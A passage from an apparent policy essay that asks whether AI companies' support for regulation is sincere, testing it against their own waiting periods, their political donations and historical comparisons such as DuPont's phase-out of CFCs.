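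*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and a deal with China. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei could still be right that the delay puts Anthropic at a serious disadvantage, because most of what one company gives up in a race goes to its rivals, which is also the best argument for a rule that binds every company.

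### Conduct that would tell the motives apart

The clearest evidence of whether an AI developer sincerely supports limits would be its response to a bill with specific numbers. A company that believes in limits should be willing to name a threshold, an inspector and a penalty. It should also accept terms that favor a rival, which might be a ceiling that lets OpenAI catch up with Anthropic or a waiting period that keeps Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Support that disappears whenever the terms favor a rival would suggest commercial interest.

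A company's own practice is also evidence of whether it believes in the rules it lobbies for. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require at least 60. The company may still believe in the longer wait, since it might lose customers if it waited 60 days alone. If its competitors adopted a 60-day wait and Anthropic still refused to go beyond 14, the risk of losing customers would no longer explain the difference.

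Political donations provide another test. If OpenAI's executives want binding limits, they have little reason to fund a group that attacks the sponsors of much milder laws. Brockman has stopped giving but has not, as far as is known, asked for his first $25 million back. As with the methane rule, the best test of whether support is strategic would be whether it lasts when the threat of regulation fades. Anthropic passed a version of this test in 2025 by defending state laws while the federal government was hostile to regulation. OpenAI has not faced such a period since making its proposal.

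### Where the comparison fails

When DuPont gave up CFCs, they were a mature product with flat prices and a small part of its business. AI is nearly all that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier, but the company was still losing money, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A company that must keep raising money on the promise of growth will find it harder than DuPont did to accept a permanent limit, even if its chips have other uses.

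Governments also want AI for themselves. Amodei's main reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, whereas no country thought that making more CFCs would help it win a war. Saudi Arabia's position on oil is a closer parallel, because the government that would have to impose a limit has its own reasons not to. Governments' interest in AI makes a strict national rule less likely and a treaty harder to negotiate. It also lets companies argue against regulation on patriotic grounds, and they may be right.

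The AI executives Altman and Amodei warn publicly that their products could be dangerous, whereas the Global Climate Coalition spent years disputing that its members' products caused harm. Their employees hold them to these warnings more effectively than oil workers could have, because skilled AI researchers can easily find work at a competitor. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practice persuaded them to join, and that those companies then become more interested in it.

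Most of the proposed AI rules would not take any product off the market. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave every existing model on sale, and even the speed limit would only postpone the use of new models in research. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol eventually ended CFC production, and a serious climate treaty would leave most of the world's coal in the ground. Disputes over these AI rules may therefore most resemble the fights over methane leaks and fuel economy, in which most companies accepted that there would be a rule and worked to weaken it.
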